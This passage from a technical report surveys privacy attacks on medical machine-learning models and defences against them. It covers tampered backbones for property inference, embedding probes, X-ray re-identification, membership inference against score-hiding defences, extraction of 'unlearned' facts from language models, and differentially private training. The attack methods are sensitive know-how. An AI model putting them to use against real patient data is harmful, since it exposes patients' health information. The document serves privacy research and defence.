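Patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages. A model trained only on the replies doesn't learn to write those messages, so it generates them from its pretraining. Counting the men and women among the patients it generates then gives a worse estimate of the sex ratio than always answering 50%. A hospital can therefore reduce this leak by training only on the replies, which are all the model has to write, though the word-frequency attack still recovers some information. But diagnoses appear in both the patients' messages and the replies, and counting recovered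 the shares of mental and digestive disorders to within 2 percentage points whether Llama-3 was trained on the replies alone or on whole conversations.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, propose a defence that needs no access to the original data. The developer chooses a public target, such as 50% female, and continues training the model, rewarding it for generating whichever kind of patient falls short of that target. The paper reports that this worked against both attacks and kept the model useful. But the developer has to know which fact to hide, and the training directly controls only the share that the counting attack measures.

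Property inference against adapted image classifiers is much harder unless the attacker supplied the backbone. In *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2023) tried to detect whether a training set of 10,000 images included any of a particular person or group. With ordinary backbones, the AUC was never above 0.65. When they tampered with the backbone, the AUC was at least 0.89 if ten of the images showed that person or group, and 1.0 if a hundred did.

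They trained the backbone so that certain features are zero for every image without the property. During fine-tuning, the update to a weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies:

∂loss/∂W = (∂loss/∂z) · f(x),

where f(x) is the feature and z is the layer's output before its activation function. If the feature is always zero, the gradient never changes the weight. The attacker looks at those weights in the published model, and if they have moved from their starting values, the training set included the person. The attacker doesn't need any of the training images, only other pictures of the same person. The tampering lowered accuracy on the main tasks by less than 0.9%, so good performance does not show that a backbone is safe. The hospital should get its ResNet-50 from a source it trusts.

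### What embeddings reveal

The hospital's scan classifier has no input field for age or sex, so an attacker can't infer them by trying different values. But a scan's embedding, the 2,048 features from the backbone, may reveal both. To infer sex, for example, the attacker trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the embeddings of people whose sex is known, then uses it to predict the sex of other people from their embeddings.

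Probes can work because a network keeps features that help it tell images apart, including differences in anatomy that also depend on age or sex. *X-ray Recognition* (Liang, 2023) cites earlier work in which models accurately predicted race, gender and age from chest X-rays. The weights-based attack by Jayaraman and Evans is also a kind of probe. They set the ethnicity field to Hispanic for every patient and looked for the ten neurons that still responded most strongly to patients who really were Hispanic. The network was not trained to predict ethnicity, but its neurons had picked up patterns in the other fields that were associated with ethnicity.

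Someone who has a patient's scan could train a classifier to predict the patient's sex from it, so embeddings add the most risk when an attacker gets them without the scans, for instance because the hospital thought saved embeddings were anonymous and sent them to a partner. The hospital should protect saved embeddings as carefully as the scans.

A failed probe is weak evidence of safety. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's history of diagnoses, tests and treatments. Probes that used the model's embeddings to predict infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness did no better than guessing. But when the researchers gave the model the first fifty entries of a record and had it generate the rest, it predicted the same conditions with AUCs of 0.72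 to 0.75. The model must have represented some of that information, so the probes probably missed it.

Those AUCs don't show memorisation either, because a model that has learned medicine should also predict some diagnoses for people outside its training data. In one case, a low count of certain immune cells led the model to predict HIV, which is a reasonable inference. In another, the record contained little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls, and 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse.

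To separate the two explanations, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorised that patient. In the two examples they show, the prediction was similar at nearby ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. This test takes little compute, but it can miss memorisation that is triggered by the rest of the record.

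### Predictions that lean towards a patient's past

A more reliable test compares models trained with and without the patient's records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, did this with heart traces, chest X-rays and emergency-department records. They split each patient's records by date and trained 200 models per dataset, each on the older records of a random half of the patients. They tested the models on the newer records, which no model had trained on.

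Predictions for some returning patients were biased towards their earlier state of health, an effect the paper calls memorisation bias. Suppose a woman contributed three normal heart traces to the training data and comes back with a heart attack. A model trained on her old traces may give the heart attack a lower probability than an otherwise identical model trained without them.

Most predictions barely changed, but a few changed by more than 70 percentage points. In the emergency-department data, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of the newer records and 94% of the older ones it could have trained on. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, the figures were 0.04% and 0.8%. When Knolle and colleagues instead divided the models into two groups at random, they found no significant differences. In one collection of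 heart traces, they found effects more than 25 years after a patient's last training record.

Among the affected records, models trained on a patient's past records missed more new conditions. They were also more accurate for patients whose health had not changed, so a hospital that tests a model on returning patients could overestimate its accuracy. Knolle and colleagues call the number of missed diagnoses modest, and they measured these errors only on records where they had already detected an effect, so the results don't give the risk to a typical patient.

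Pretraining doesn't rule out the problem, because the X-ray models had it even though they started from a network trained on everyday photographs. The hospital's patients might be more affected, since each contributes a tenth of the examples of a disease, but the study did not test datasets that small. The hospital can keep a list of its fifty patients and have a doctor read their follow-up scans without the model. Another clinic that downloads the adapter couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know who the patients are.

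Memorisation bias also makes membership inference easier, because the attacker can use a newer scan instead of the one in the training data. In principle, the direction of the bias could also reveal the earlier diagnosis, though Knolle and colleagues did not test this attack.

Differential privacy worked much better when it protected patients instead of single records. With record-level protection at ε = 1, many predictions still changed. With patient-level protection, Knolle and colleagues found at most two affected newer heart traces in either collection, even at very weak privacy settings. However, they trained those models on only one record per patient, which lowered diagnostic accuracy.

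### From an unnamed record to a name

A patient's old and new records resemble each other, which also makes re-identification possible. The attacker has to obtain an unnamed record, such as a reconstructed scan, and match it to a named one.

Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, measured how well the matching works for chest X-rays. They trained a network to decide whether two images showed the same patient, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 people. It classified 95.6% of 100,000 test pairs correctly, half of them from the same patient, with an AUC of 0.994. The network relied mainly on anatomy, especially the shape of the lungs and ribs, and new diseases hardly affected it. A similar version recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those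 taken twelve years apart.

Despite these figures, an attacker who searches a large archive can't trust every match. The network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different patients, so comparing one X-ray with 100,000 from strangers would produce about 1,800 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works better. The top-ranked image came from the right patient 99.6% of the time, and up to 94% of the time in outside collections. But these rates assume the collection contains another X-ray of the patient, which an attacker usually can't be sure of.

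The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) ties the risk of re-identification to whether an intruder is likely to have a nearly complete register of comparable images for the population. Heart traces may be just as easy to link as images. Memorisation bias that lasts 25 years suggests they contain lasting personal patterns, but it doesn't show how accurately someone could match two traces.

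Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an attacker reconstructs 5% of the hospital's scans, 40% of the patients appear in a named archive, and the matching works 90% of the time. The attacker would identify 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.8% of the patients, or about one of the fifty. The 90% may be too high, because Packhäuser and colleagues matched real X-rays, and a blurred reconstruction 64 pixels wide would probably be harder to match.

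How the hospital adapts its model mainly affects the 5%. Using more patients per disease or publishing less of the model can lower that figure, but neither changes which archives exist or how well other people's software matches scans. An exception is a backbone fine-tuned to tell patients apart. Liang trained a network this way on chest X-rays, using the same approach as face recognition. A hospital that published such a backbone would also give attackers the matching software.

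## Defences without a mathematical guarantee

With only ten scans per disease, the hospital's model will probably fail its membership test. The hospital can then change how it trains the model, change the data or restrict access, and many of these measures reduce accuracy only slightly. But unlike differential privacy, none of them puts a proven limit on an attacker's success, so the evidence that each one works is only as strong as the attacks people have tried against it.

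### How a weak test flatters a defence

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that many published defences are weaker than they look. They say developers often test a defence with weak attacks or attacks that ignore how it works, average the results over all records, and compare the defence with poorly tuned versions of DP-SGD, the standard differentially private training method.

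Aerni and colleagues show how misleading an average can be by inventing a "defence" that publishes only whether one particular person was in the training data. That person has no privacy, but in a test on 50,000 records, an attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence passes.

They then tested five real defences on CIFAR-10. For each defence, they trained 64 models on 49,500 pictures plus a random half of 500 others, and ran LiRA on the 500. They then replaced the 500 with canaries that imitate the most exposed records. For most defences, the canaries were pictures with random wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. They also adapted the attack to the defence where necessary. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

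| Defence | How it works | Ordinary pictures, LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.4% | 100% | 94.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model on synthetic pictures | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92.4% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Learns features without using labels | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
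| SELENA | Trains the final model on other models' predictions | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93.1% |
| HAMP | Makes the model less confident and disguises its scores | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | Limits each example's influence and adds noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | The same | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |

DFKD had the lowest leakage of the five defences on ordinary pictures and the second-highest on canaries. Both versions of DP-SGD protected the canaries better than any of the five, even though they used so little noise that their formal guarantees were meaningless (ε was in the thousands or far higher). This advantage disappeared when Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to 91.8% accuracy. The TPR on canaries rose to 63%, so SELENA was both more accurate and more private than DP-SGD.

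These models were trained from scratch on thousands of pictures per class, so the percentages don't predict the hospital's results. The canaries are artificial, but without any defence, the most exposed real pictures were nearly as easy to detect. Those pictures tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. A set of fifty rare-disease scans could easily include a wrong diagnosis. The hospital can imitate such an error by giving a borrowed scan the wrong label and adding it to the training data of half its test models. It should add only one such scan at a time, because five would make up about a tenth of the training data.

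*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts the critique and agrees that tests should focus on vulnerable records. Jebreel and colleagues come closest to opposing the critique, arguing that LiRA looks strong partly because researchers have attacked badly overfitted models.

### Reducing overfitting

Early stopping ends training once the error on held-out data stops improving. Regularisation makes it harder for a model to fit individual examples, for instance by shrinking its weights or switching off random units during training. Developers can also train on flipped, cropped or mixed copies of the images. All of these methods narrow the gap between the model's confidence on training examples and on unseen ones, which membership attacks exploit.

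When Jebreel and colleagues combined several such measures on CIFAR-10, the ratio of test loss to training loss fell from 71 to 1.9. As described earlier, LiRA's TPR fell to about a quarter, and starting from a pretrained model lowered it much further. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the measures alone, and to 97% with a pretrained model as well. Developers therefore have good reason to use these measures even apart from privacy.

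Those results are averages over all records, so they don't answer the objection about exposed individuals. Jebreel and colleagues also found that the most exposed records change when the experiment is repeated. Across twelve runs that differed only in random seed, any two runs agreed on about half of the records LiRA identified at the strictest threshold, but all twelve agreed on only 7.6%. A hospital that removed the patients flagged in one run would miss others. The overall ranking of records was more stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between runs, so the hospital should look at a larger group near the top of the ranking. The instability does not protect a patient who is exposed in the version the hospital publishes.

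RelaxLoss kept the average training loss high but left the canaries exposed, so this kind of defence can fail. Early stopping may not prevent reconstruction either. In Maciazek and Allison's experiments, described earlier, stopping after a single pass through the data made no noticeable difference.

Training fewer parameters also limits how closely a model can fit its examples. Head-only training and FiLM leaked much less than full fine-tuning in the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier. But at ten shots on CIFAR-100, LiRA still found most members in head-only models, and attackers have reconstructed training images from heads about as small as the hospital's. A small adapter is a sensible starting point for the hospital, but it still needs testing.

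### The loss gap as a warning sign

A developer who fine-tunes a language model usually tracks its average loss on the training texts and on held-out validation texts. In a master's thesis, Moreno Ribas (2026) found that the gap between these losses correlates strongly with membership risk. The thesis tested five attacks on five fine-tuning methods, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, with three model sizes and after each of five epochs. Across these 375 tests, the correlation between the gap and attack success ranged from 0.838 to 0.996, depending on the attack. A widening gap is therefore a good reason to stop training, and a developer can measure it without running an attack.

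Some individuals can still be at risk when the gap is small, because the gap is a difference between two averages. Suppose the average loss is 0.30 on the hospital's fifty training reports and 0.32 on new ones. Training might have lowered the loss on every report by 0.02, or it might have lowered the loss on one patient's report by 1.0 and left the other forty-nine unchanged. For a classifier, a drop of 1.0 could mean that the probability of the right answer rose from 35% to 95%, which could make it easy to tell that the patient's report was in the training data.

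With so few reports, the hospital could not even measure a gap of 0.02 reliably. If the standard deviation of losses across reports is 0.5, the difference in mean loss between two groups of fifty has a standard error of 0.1.

The correlation also doesn't establish a safe loss ratio. Jebreel and colleagues found that the ratio was strongly related to LiRA's success, but similar ratios could mean different risks on different datasets. A model trained on shopping records had a ratio of 1.7 and a TPR of 4.5% at an FPR of 0.1%, while a pretrained model adapted to CIFAR-100 had a slightly higher ratio, 1.8, but a TPR of only 2.4%. The risk at a given ratio also depends on the attack. Moreno Ribas found that attacks that compare the fine-tuned model with its base model become effective at lower levels of overfitting.

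### Hiding scores and limiting queries

A hospital that keeps the model on its own server can round the percentages it returns, but the rounding must be very coarse to help much. In the invented LiRA example, a typical score was 98.2% for models trained with a scan and 88.1% for models trained without it. Rounded to the nearest 10%, these become 100% and 90%, which are still easy to tell apart.

Other defences deliberately alter the scores. MemGuard, as *TIER* (2026) describes it, makes small changes to the scores to confuse an attacker's classifier. MemGuard doesn't stop attacks that use attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image influenced the model's answer. A hospital that offers doctors such maps would give attackers another source of evidence.

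HAMP replaces the model's scores with random ones and keeps only the order of the classes. To get around this, Aerni and colleagues submitted 18 flipped or shifted copies of each picture, recorded which copies the model classified correctly, and used shadow models to learn which patterns indicate membership. On ordinary pictures, this attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA did.

Query limits mainly prevent mass searches. At 100 queries a day, an insurer would need nearly three years to check an archive of 100,000 scans. But testing a single patient may take only one query, and even 18 would fit within the daily limit. Logins and logs help the hospital investigate misuse if attackers can't open many accounts. None of these defences would protect the hospital's planned release, which includes the weights.

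### Changing the training data

Removing names, addresses and record numbers from reports reduces what an extraction attack can reveal. *Mind the Hook* (2026) tested this on systems that retrieve private documents and put them in a language model's prompt. Without a defence, attackers recovered about 18 of 50 planted email addresses. Replacing identifying details with substitutes cut that by 95.6%, to fewer than one on average. A filter for email patterns in the output reduced leakage of synthetic addresses by only about 10%. The planted-address test did not cover people's names, which are harder to recognise than email addresses.

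Even removing every name would do little against membership inference, because an insurer with a copy of the original report can delete the same names and submit the rest to the model. Similarly, removing the name from a scan's file leaves the image itself unchanged.

Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to copy a record exactly. Near-duplicates can also weaken a defence, as Aerni and colleagues showed with SELENA, which trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on predictions for each picture from models that did not train on that picture. But a model trained on a mislabelled picture may predict the same wrong label for a near-duplicate, and the final model may then learn that label. The TPR for mislabelled pictures was 14% without added duplicates and 53% when half of the models also trained on a correctly labelled copy. It was almost 100% when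 every model trained on a copy with the same wrong label.

The hospital's most likely near-duplicates are repeat scans of one patient. Removing them can shift the risk to other people. If one patient supplied eight of the ten scans of disease C, deleting seven of those eight reduces that patient's share of the class from four-fifths to a third, but raises the share of each of the other two scans from a tenth to a third. The hospital therefore needs to add scans from more patients as well as remove duplicates.

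A model trained only on synthetic pictures can still leak information about the real scans. In DFKD, the developer trains a first model on the private data, uses it to guide a generator of synthetic pictures, and then trains the final model on those pictures and the first model's predictions for them. Some researchers have argued that this method is private because the synthetic pictures don't look like the originals, but the attack found 72% of the canaries, presumably because the first model's predictions still carried information about them.

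Maciazek and Allison suggest another option for future work, a distilled dataset, which is a small artificial set that can replace the original in training. Aerni and colleagues did not test one such method because earlier researchers had already circumvented it. A hospital that uses synthetic scans should run its membership test on the whole process, with each patient's real scan included or left out at the first step.

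### Disguising images before sending them to the cloud

Some defences protect images from the company that runs the model rather than from its users. This matters for few-shot services in the cloud because customers have to upload their own labelled examples, such as face photographs for a login system. Parnami, Usama and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning*, proposed that customers blur, pixelate or add noise to every image before uploading it.

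On the server, one network partly removes the noise and a second turns each image into an embedding. The service stores the average embedding for each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average is nearest to the image's embedding. The developer trains both networks beforehand on public images disguised in the same way, because a few-shot model trained on clear images works poorly on disguised ones.

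This hides detail from the cloud operator and from anyone who breaks into the server, but it isn't designed to stop users from inferring who was in the customer's examples. Parnami and colleagues set aside membership inference and model inversion because the networks learn only from public data. But the stored averages come from the customer's private images. With five examples per class, each image contributes a fifth of its class average, so someone who can query the service might still detect that it was included.

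Blurring a face doesn't guarantee anonymity either, since face recognition may still identify it. One of the four disguises satisfies a form of differential privacy, but in the experiments it was set to protect a single pixel at ε = 3. For two images that differ in 100 pixels, the guarantee weakens to ε = 300, which is useless. The hospital would also have to check that blurring its scans doesn't erase small tumours.

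Homomorphic encryption can hide the images more completely, because the server computes on data it cannot read. Parnami and colleagues note that it takes much more computing, and that an attacker may still learn about the training data from the model's exact answers.

### Deleting a patient after training

A patient may ask the hospital to remove her data after it has trained the model. For a small classifier, the hospital can simply delete her scan and train again. If it has published the old model, however, people may keep their copies, and someone with both versions can compare them. In the simplified classifier that stores class averages, let m̂ be the old average of ten scans and m̂′ the new average of nine. The deleted scan is then exactly

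x = 10m̂ − 9m̂′.

A real head doesn't store averages, but comparing two versions could still reveal more about the deleted patient than either version alone.

Retraining a large language model can cost too much, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which are meant to adjust the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the deleted data. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether these methods remove information or only make it harder to extract. Microsoft Research publicised the work on 30 November in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*.

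Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on facts about 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn the facts about two of them. On a standard measure, three of the methods produced models that closely resembled one that had never trained on those two authors. But when a second language model repeatedly reworded the questions, the models revealed those facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% without any unlearning.

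These percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered. An automated judge counted even partial answers as successes, and it agreed with a human in only seven of ten cases. In two of the three disagreements, it had counted a wrong answer as a leak. Some facts are also easy to guess, such as that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A fair baseline would be the success rate of the same questions on a model never trained on the two authors. The study also used the judge's scores to choose which questions to reword and try again. An outsider wouldn't have those scores, because they depend on the true answers. Still, the study gives a hospital good reason not to accept a deletion claim based only on direct questions.

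Two other methods left the model's weights unchanged and tried to suppress the facts through the prompt. They scored close to zero on the standard measure when the number of authors to forget rose to twenty. Anyone with the weights could also run the model without that prompt.

Newer methods score better. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds a procedure to existing unlearning methods. On the same set of invented authors, with an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised average scores from about 0.75 to 0.90 for forgetting the chosen facts and keeping the others. It also improved the leakage score, but smaller models tended to forget too much. A hospital considering such a method should still test it with reworded questions and compare the answers with those of a model trained without the patient's reports.

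## Training with differential privacy on few examples

Differentially private training limits every attack on the finished model, but it also makes the model less accurate, especially when the training set is small. The hospital therefore has to find out whether a model trained this way on fifty scans would still be worth using.

### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD changes ordinary training in two ways. It limits how much any one example can affect the model, then adds enough noise to hide that effect. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, set out the general procedure. At each step, the software:

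1. draws a random batch, including each example independently with the same probability;
2. computes a separate gradient for each example, with one number per trained parameter;
3. clips each gradient to length C, by multiplying it by C/length if it is longer than C;
4. sums the clipped gradients and adds noise to every number in the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC;
5. divides by the batch size and uses the result to update the model.

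Clipping ensures that adding or removing one scan changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Without it, an unusual scan could have a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. A program called a privacy accountant then calculates the total ε from σ, the sampling probability, the number of steps and δ. Users can query the finished model any number of times without increasing ε, but retraining on the same patients would increase it.

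Batch normalisation and mismatched sampling can both invalidate the privacy calculation. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, rescales each image using the others in its batch. One image can then affect other images' gradients, and clipping its own gradient doesn't limit that effect. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, describe replacements such as group normalisation, which treats each image separately. The sampling method must also match the one used in the privacy calculation. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, point out that existing software often splits the data into batches of a fixed size instead of drawing each example independently.

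### Why scarcity costs so much accuracy

The noise added in step 4 doesn't depend on how many scans are in the batch, but step 5 divides it by that number. At the same σ, the noise in the average gradient is therefore σC/50 for a full batch of 50 scans and σC/5,000 for a full batch of 5,000, so it is 100 times larger for the small dataset. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C in either case, so the small dataset has a much weaker signal relative to the noise.

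If the hospital uses all fifty scans at every step and wants ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001, it needs a σ of about 3.73 times the square root of the number of steps, or 37 for 100 steps. Each number in the average gradient then gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.75C. Over the 10,245 parameters of the head, the noise is about 75 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. With 5,000 scans, it would be 0.75 times as long.

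That ratio of 75 exaggerates the problem. If the gradients point the same way at every step, they add up while the noise partly cancels, so the ratio falls to 7.5 after 100 steps. The noise is also spread over all 10,245 directions, while a good pretrained model may need to learn in only a few of them. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for linear regression. If the public and private tasks share a small set of important directions, public data can be used to find them, and the amount of private data needed then depends mainly on the number of those directions.

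### How much more data private training needs

Tobaben and colleagues ran the baseline study of few-shot private training in 2023. The table shows accuracy with the hospital's ResNet-50 architecture on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%.

| Shots | Trained parameters | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Head | 20.5% | 65.5% | 83.5% |
| 10 | FiLM and head | 21.4% | 67.0% | 86.5% |
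| 10 | All | 9.9% | 28.0% | 86.3% |
| 100 | Head | 82.0% | 89.1% | 90.3% |
| 100 | FiLM and head | 78.3% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| 100 | All | 74.3% | 90.1% | 93.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the private models learned almost nothing from ten shots at ε = 1. With 100 shots they were useful, and a larger backbone, ViT-B/16, exceeded 90% accuracy at ε = 1. But CIFAR-10 closely resembles the photographs used for pretraining. On SVHN, whose images of house numbers are less similar to those photographs, the same backbone reached just over 20% accuracy with 100 shots at ε = 2, compared with about 90% without differential privacy.

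Tobaben and colleagues also calculated that, to match ordinary training at five or ten shots, private training needs on average 4 to 8 times as many examples at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. The lower end of each range is for simpler adaptation, such as training only the head. The increase from ε = 8 to ε = 1 makes sense because, with a full batch, the lower ε requires roughly five times as much noise, which five times as many examples cancel out.

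By these multipliers, the hospital would need 40 to 80 patients per disease at ε = 8, or 200 to 350 at ε = 1, to match an ordinary model trained on ten. The real numbers are probably higher, because Tobaben and colleagues set δ to 1 divided by the number of examples, which is a weak setting for small datasets, and did not count the privacy loss from choosing the training settings. The multipliers were similar for easy and hard datasets, but the ordinary ten-shot model may not be worth matching on a hard dataset such as SVHN, where it was only about 30% accurate.

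Privacy can reduce accuracy only slightly when there are fewer classes and more images in each. Tobaben and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 head on 1,000 of PatchCamelyon's tissue images, about 500 per class. Accuracy was 81.2% without privacy and 77.6% at ε = 1. On 1,000 retinal photographs, accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 73.2%. However, full fine-tuning scored exactly 73.6% at every privacy level from ε = 1 to ε = 8, which suggests that the model always gave the most common diagnosis. The private head did no better, so its small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that it could detect disease.

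### Newer medical results

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found that models often stayed clinically acceptable at ε of about 10, especially in imaging. At ε of about 1, many lost substantial accuracy, with larger losses on small or varied datasets. The review covers work by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues in which the AUC for diagnosing abdominal CT scans fell from 0.997 to 0.993 at ε = 8 and to 0.92 at ε = 0.5. In Guo and colleagues' work on skin images, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to 43% at ε = 3.

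Mokhtari and colleagues tested whether methods that work on CIFAR-10 also work on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and found that several did not. For example, training on several altered copies of each image consistently helped on CIFAR-10 but usually hurt on the retinal images. Their medical datasets have about 224,000 chest X-rays and 35,000 retinal photographs. Most other public retinal collections had fewer than 100 images, and the hospital has fifty. Mokhtari and colleagues passed over those collections because they did not expect private training to work well on so few images.

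The results for radiology reports look better. Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, used private LoRA to train small language models to find abnormalities in 20,883 reports. The best F1 score, which accounts for both missed findings and false alarms, was 0.89 at a stated ε of 10, compared with 0.90 for LoRA without privacy and 0.96 for full fine-tuning.

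But the privacy level in that result is doubtful, because the paper gives the noise as σ = 1.25/ε, which ignores the number of training steps. At ε = 10, that formula gives σ = 0.125, and a single full-batch step with so little noise has an ε of about 65 at δ = 0.00001. Unless the software calculated the noise differently, the real guarantee is far weaker than the stated one. A hospital that relies on a published ε should also check how it was calculated.

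### Choosing the pretrained model and what to train

Good features matter more in private training because the added noise makes new ones harder to learn. Tramèr and Boneh showed in 2020 that, on CIFAR-10, simple private classifiers built on fixed, hand-designed image filters beat neural networks trained privately from the raw pixels. The networks needed about ten times as much private data to overtake the simple classifiers. Features learned from public photographs gave better results still, reaching 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2.

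Features from a public pretrained model can help private training even when the model can't do the task itself. Thaker and colleagues tested CLIP, a public model, on PatchCamelyon, a two-class dataset of tissue images. Without training on these images, CLIP was 51.2% accurate, close to guessing. Yet a head trained privately on CLIP's features was up to 4% more accurate than a network trained privately from scratch.

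The largest pretrained model isn't always the best choice. The table shows Mokhtari and colleagues' results for grading diabetic eye disease on the larger retinal dataset. The AUC here measures how well the model diagnoses the disease, so higher is better.

| Pretraining data | Trained parameters | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hand-designed filters) | Small network | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
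| Two billion captioned web images | Head | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet photographs | Head | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet photographs | All | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The model pretrained on ImageNet did better than a much larger one pretrained on web images. On chest X-rays, the larger model did better, and at ε = 1 a linear classifier on hand-designed filters beat both. The hospital can't rank pretrained models for CT scans from results on other kinds of image, but it can compare them on public CT scans without using any of its privacy budget.

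Results differ on how many parameters to train. In the table, training all of them was far better than training only the head once ε reached 3. Thaker and colleagues found that training only the head was better on all three of their datasets, by over 50 percentage points on one collection of satellite images. Full fine-tuning is probably better only when the pretrained features are a poor fit and there are enough examples to change them despite the noise. The retinal dataset has 35,000 images. With only ten shots, Tobaben and colleagues found full fine-tuning much worse than the alternatives.

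FiLM's usual advantage over a head also nearly disappears under strong privacy. Over 19 datasets of 1,000 images each, FiLM on a ResNet-50 was more accurate than head-only training by 7.8 percentage points without privacy, 1.1 points at ε = 8 and 0.3 points at ε = 1. If the hospital trains privately, it should start with the head, which is simpler and lets it reuse saved features.

### Clipping, batch size and the cost of tuning

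A larger clipping length C preserves more of the long gradients but adds more noise. Suppose a typical scan's gradient has length 0.5 and an unusual scan's has length 4. Setting C to 0.5 leaves the typical gradient unchanged but shortens the unusual one to an eighth of its length. Setting C to 4 leaves both unchanged but adds eight times as much noise.

Earlier theory suggested using a smaller clipping bound C for stronger privacy, to limit the noise. Rehn and colleagues found that a larger C often works better. The model learns less under heavy noise, so more examples keep large gradients, and a small C discards much of what the model still needs to learn. They saw the same pattern with weaker pretrained models. Automatic clipping, which amounts to using a very small C, did about as well as a tuned C on easy tasks but clearly worse on hard ones.

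They also found that moderate batches can work better than very large ones when computing time limits the number of passes through the data, because large batches then allow too few steps. This matters less to the hospital, because training a head on fifty scans takes so little computing that the hospital can use all fifty at every step and take as many steps as it needs.

Rehn and colleagues recommend tuning C, the batch size and the learning rate together for each task. But comparing settings on private data adds to the privacy loss, because the choice depends on the patients' data. Tobaben and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings before each final model and, like most researchers, did not count this added loss. If the hospital ran 21 full-batch trainings on its scans, each at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the total would be about ε = 5.6 under careful accounting. That total would not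 cover scans used to compare the 20 models, because the accuracy measured on those scans would affect the choice without any added noise.

The hospital should instead finalize its settings on public lung scans before using any of its own. Using scans borrowed from partner clinics would still create a privacy risk, because those patients' data would affect the published model.

### Unequal accuracy

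Clipping and noise don't affect all patients equally. Examples that are hard for the model to classify tend to have larger gradients, so clipping removes more of their contribution. When Rehn and colleagues measured this by class, a small clipping bound C heavily reduced the weight of hard classes. A larger bound restored much of the accuracy on those classes but slightly lowered it on the easy ones.

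The noise also obscures a small group's effect on the model more than a large group's. Suppose two of the hospital's fifty patients have an unusual lung anatomy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, their combined effect on the model in any one direction, over all of training, is at most about half the standard deviation of the noise. For the other 48, the limit is about 13 standard deviations. So the model might learn something from the majority but almost nothing specific to the other two.

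Few medical studies have examined differences between groups under training with differential privacy; Mohammadi and colleagues list only five. Some found that it widened the gaps, including a speech study in which certain age groups lost more accuracy, but the effect depended on the data and the task. A hospital that releases a model trained this way should report its accuracy for each disease and each large enough patient group, alongside the same figures for a model trained without differential privacy. A hospital with only fifty scans would need test scans from elsewhere to make this comparison.

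### Setting ε, δ and the privacy unit

For full-batch training, the hospital can calculate a tighter limit on membership inference than ε and δ give by themselves. The noise follows a bell curve, so the limit has the same form as the earlier formula for LiRA:

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + √T/σ),

where T is the number of steps. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, √T/σ is about 0.27, and the TPR can be at most 0.24% when the FPR is 0.1%. At ε = 8 the cap is about 7.7%, far below what the standard inequality allows but still 28 times the hospital's limit of 0.27%.

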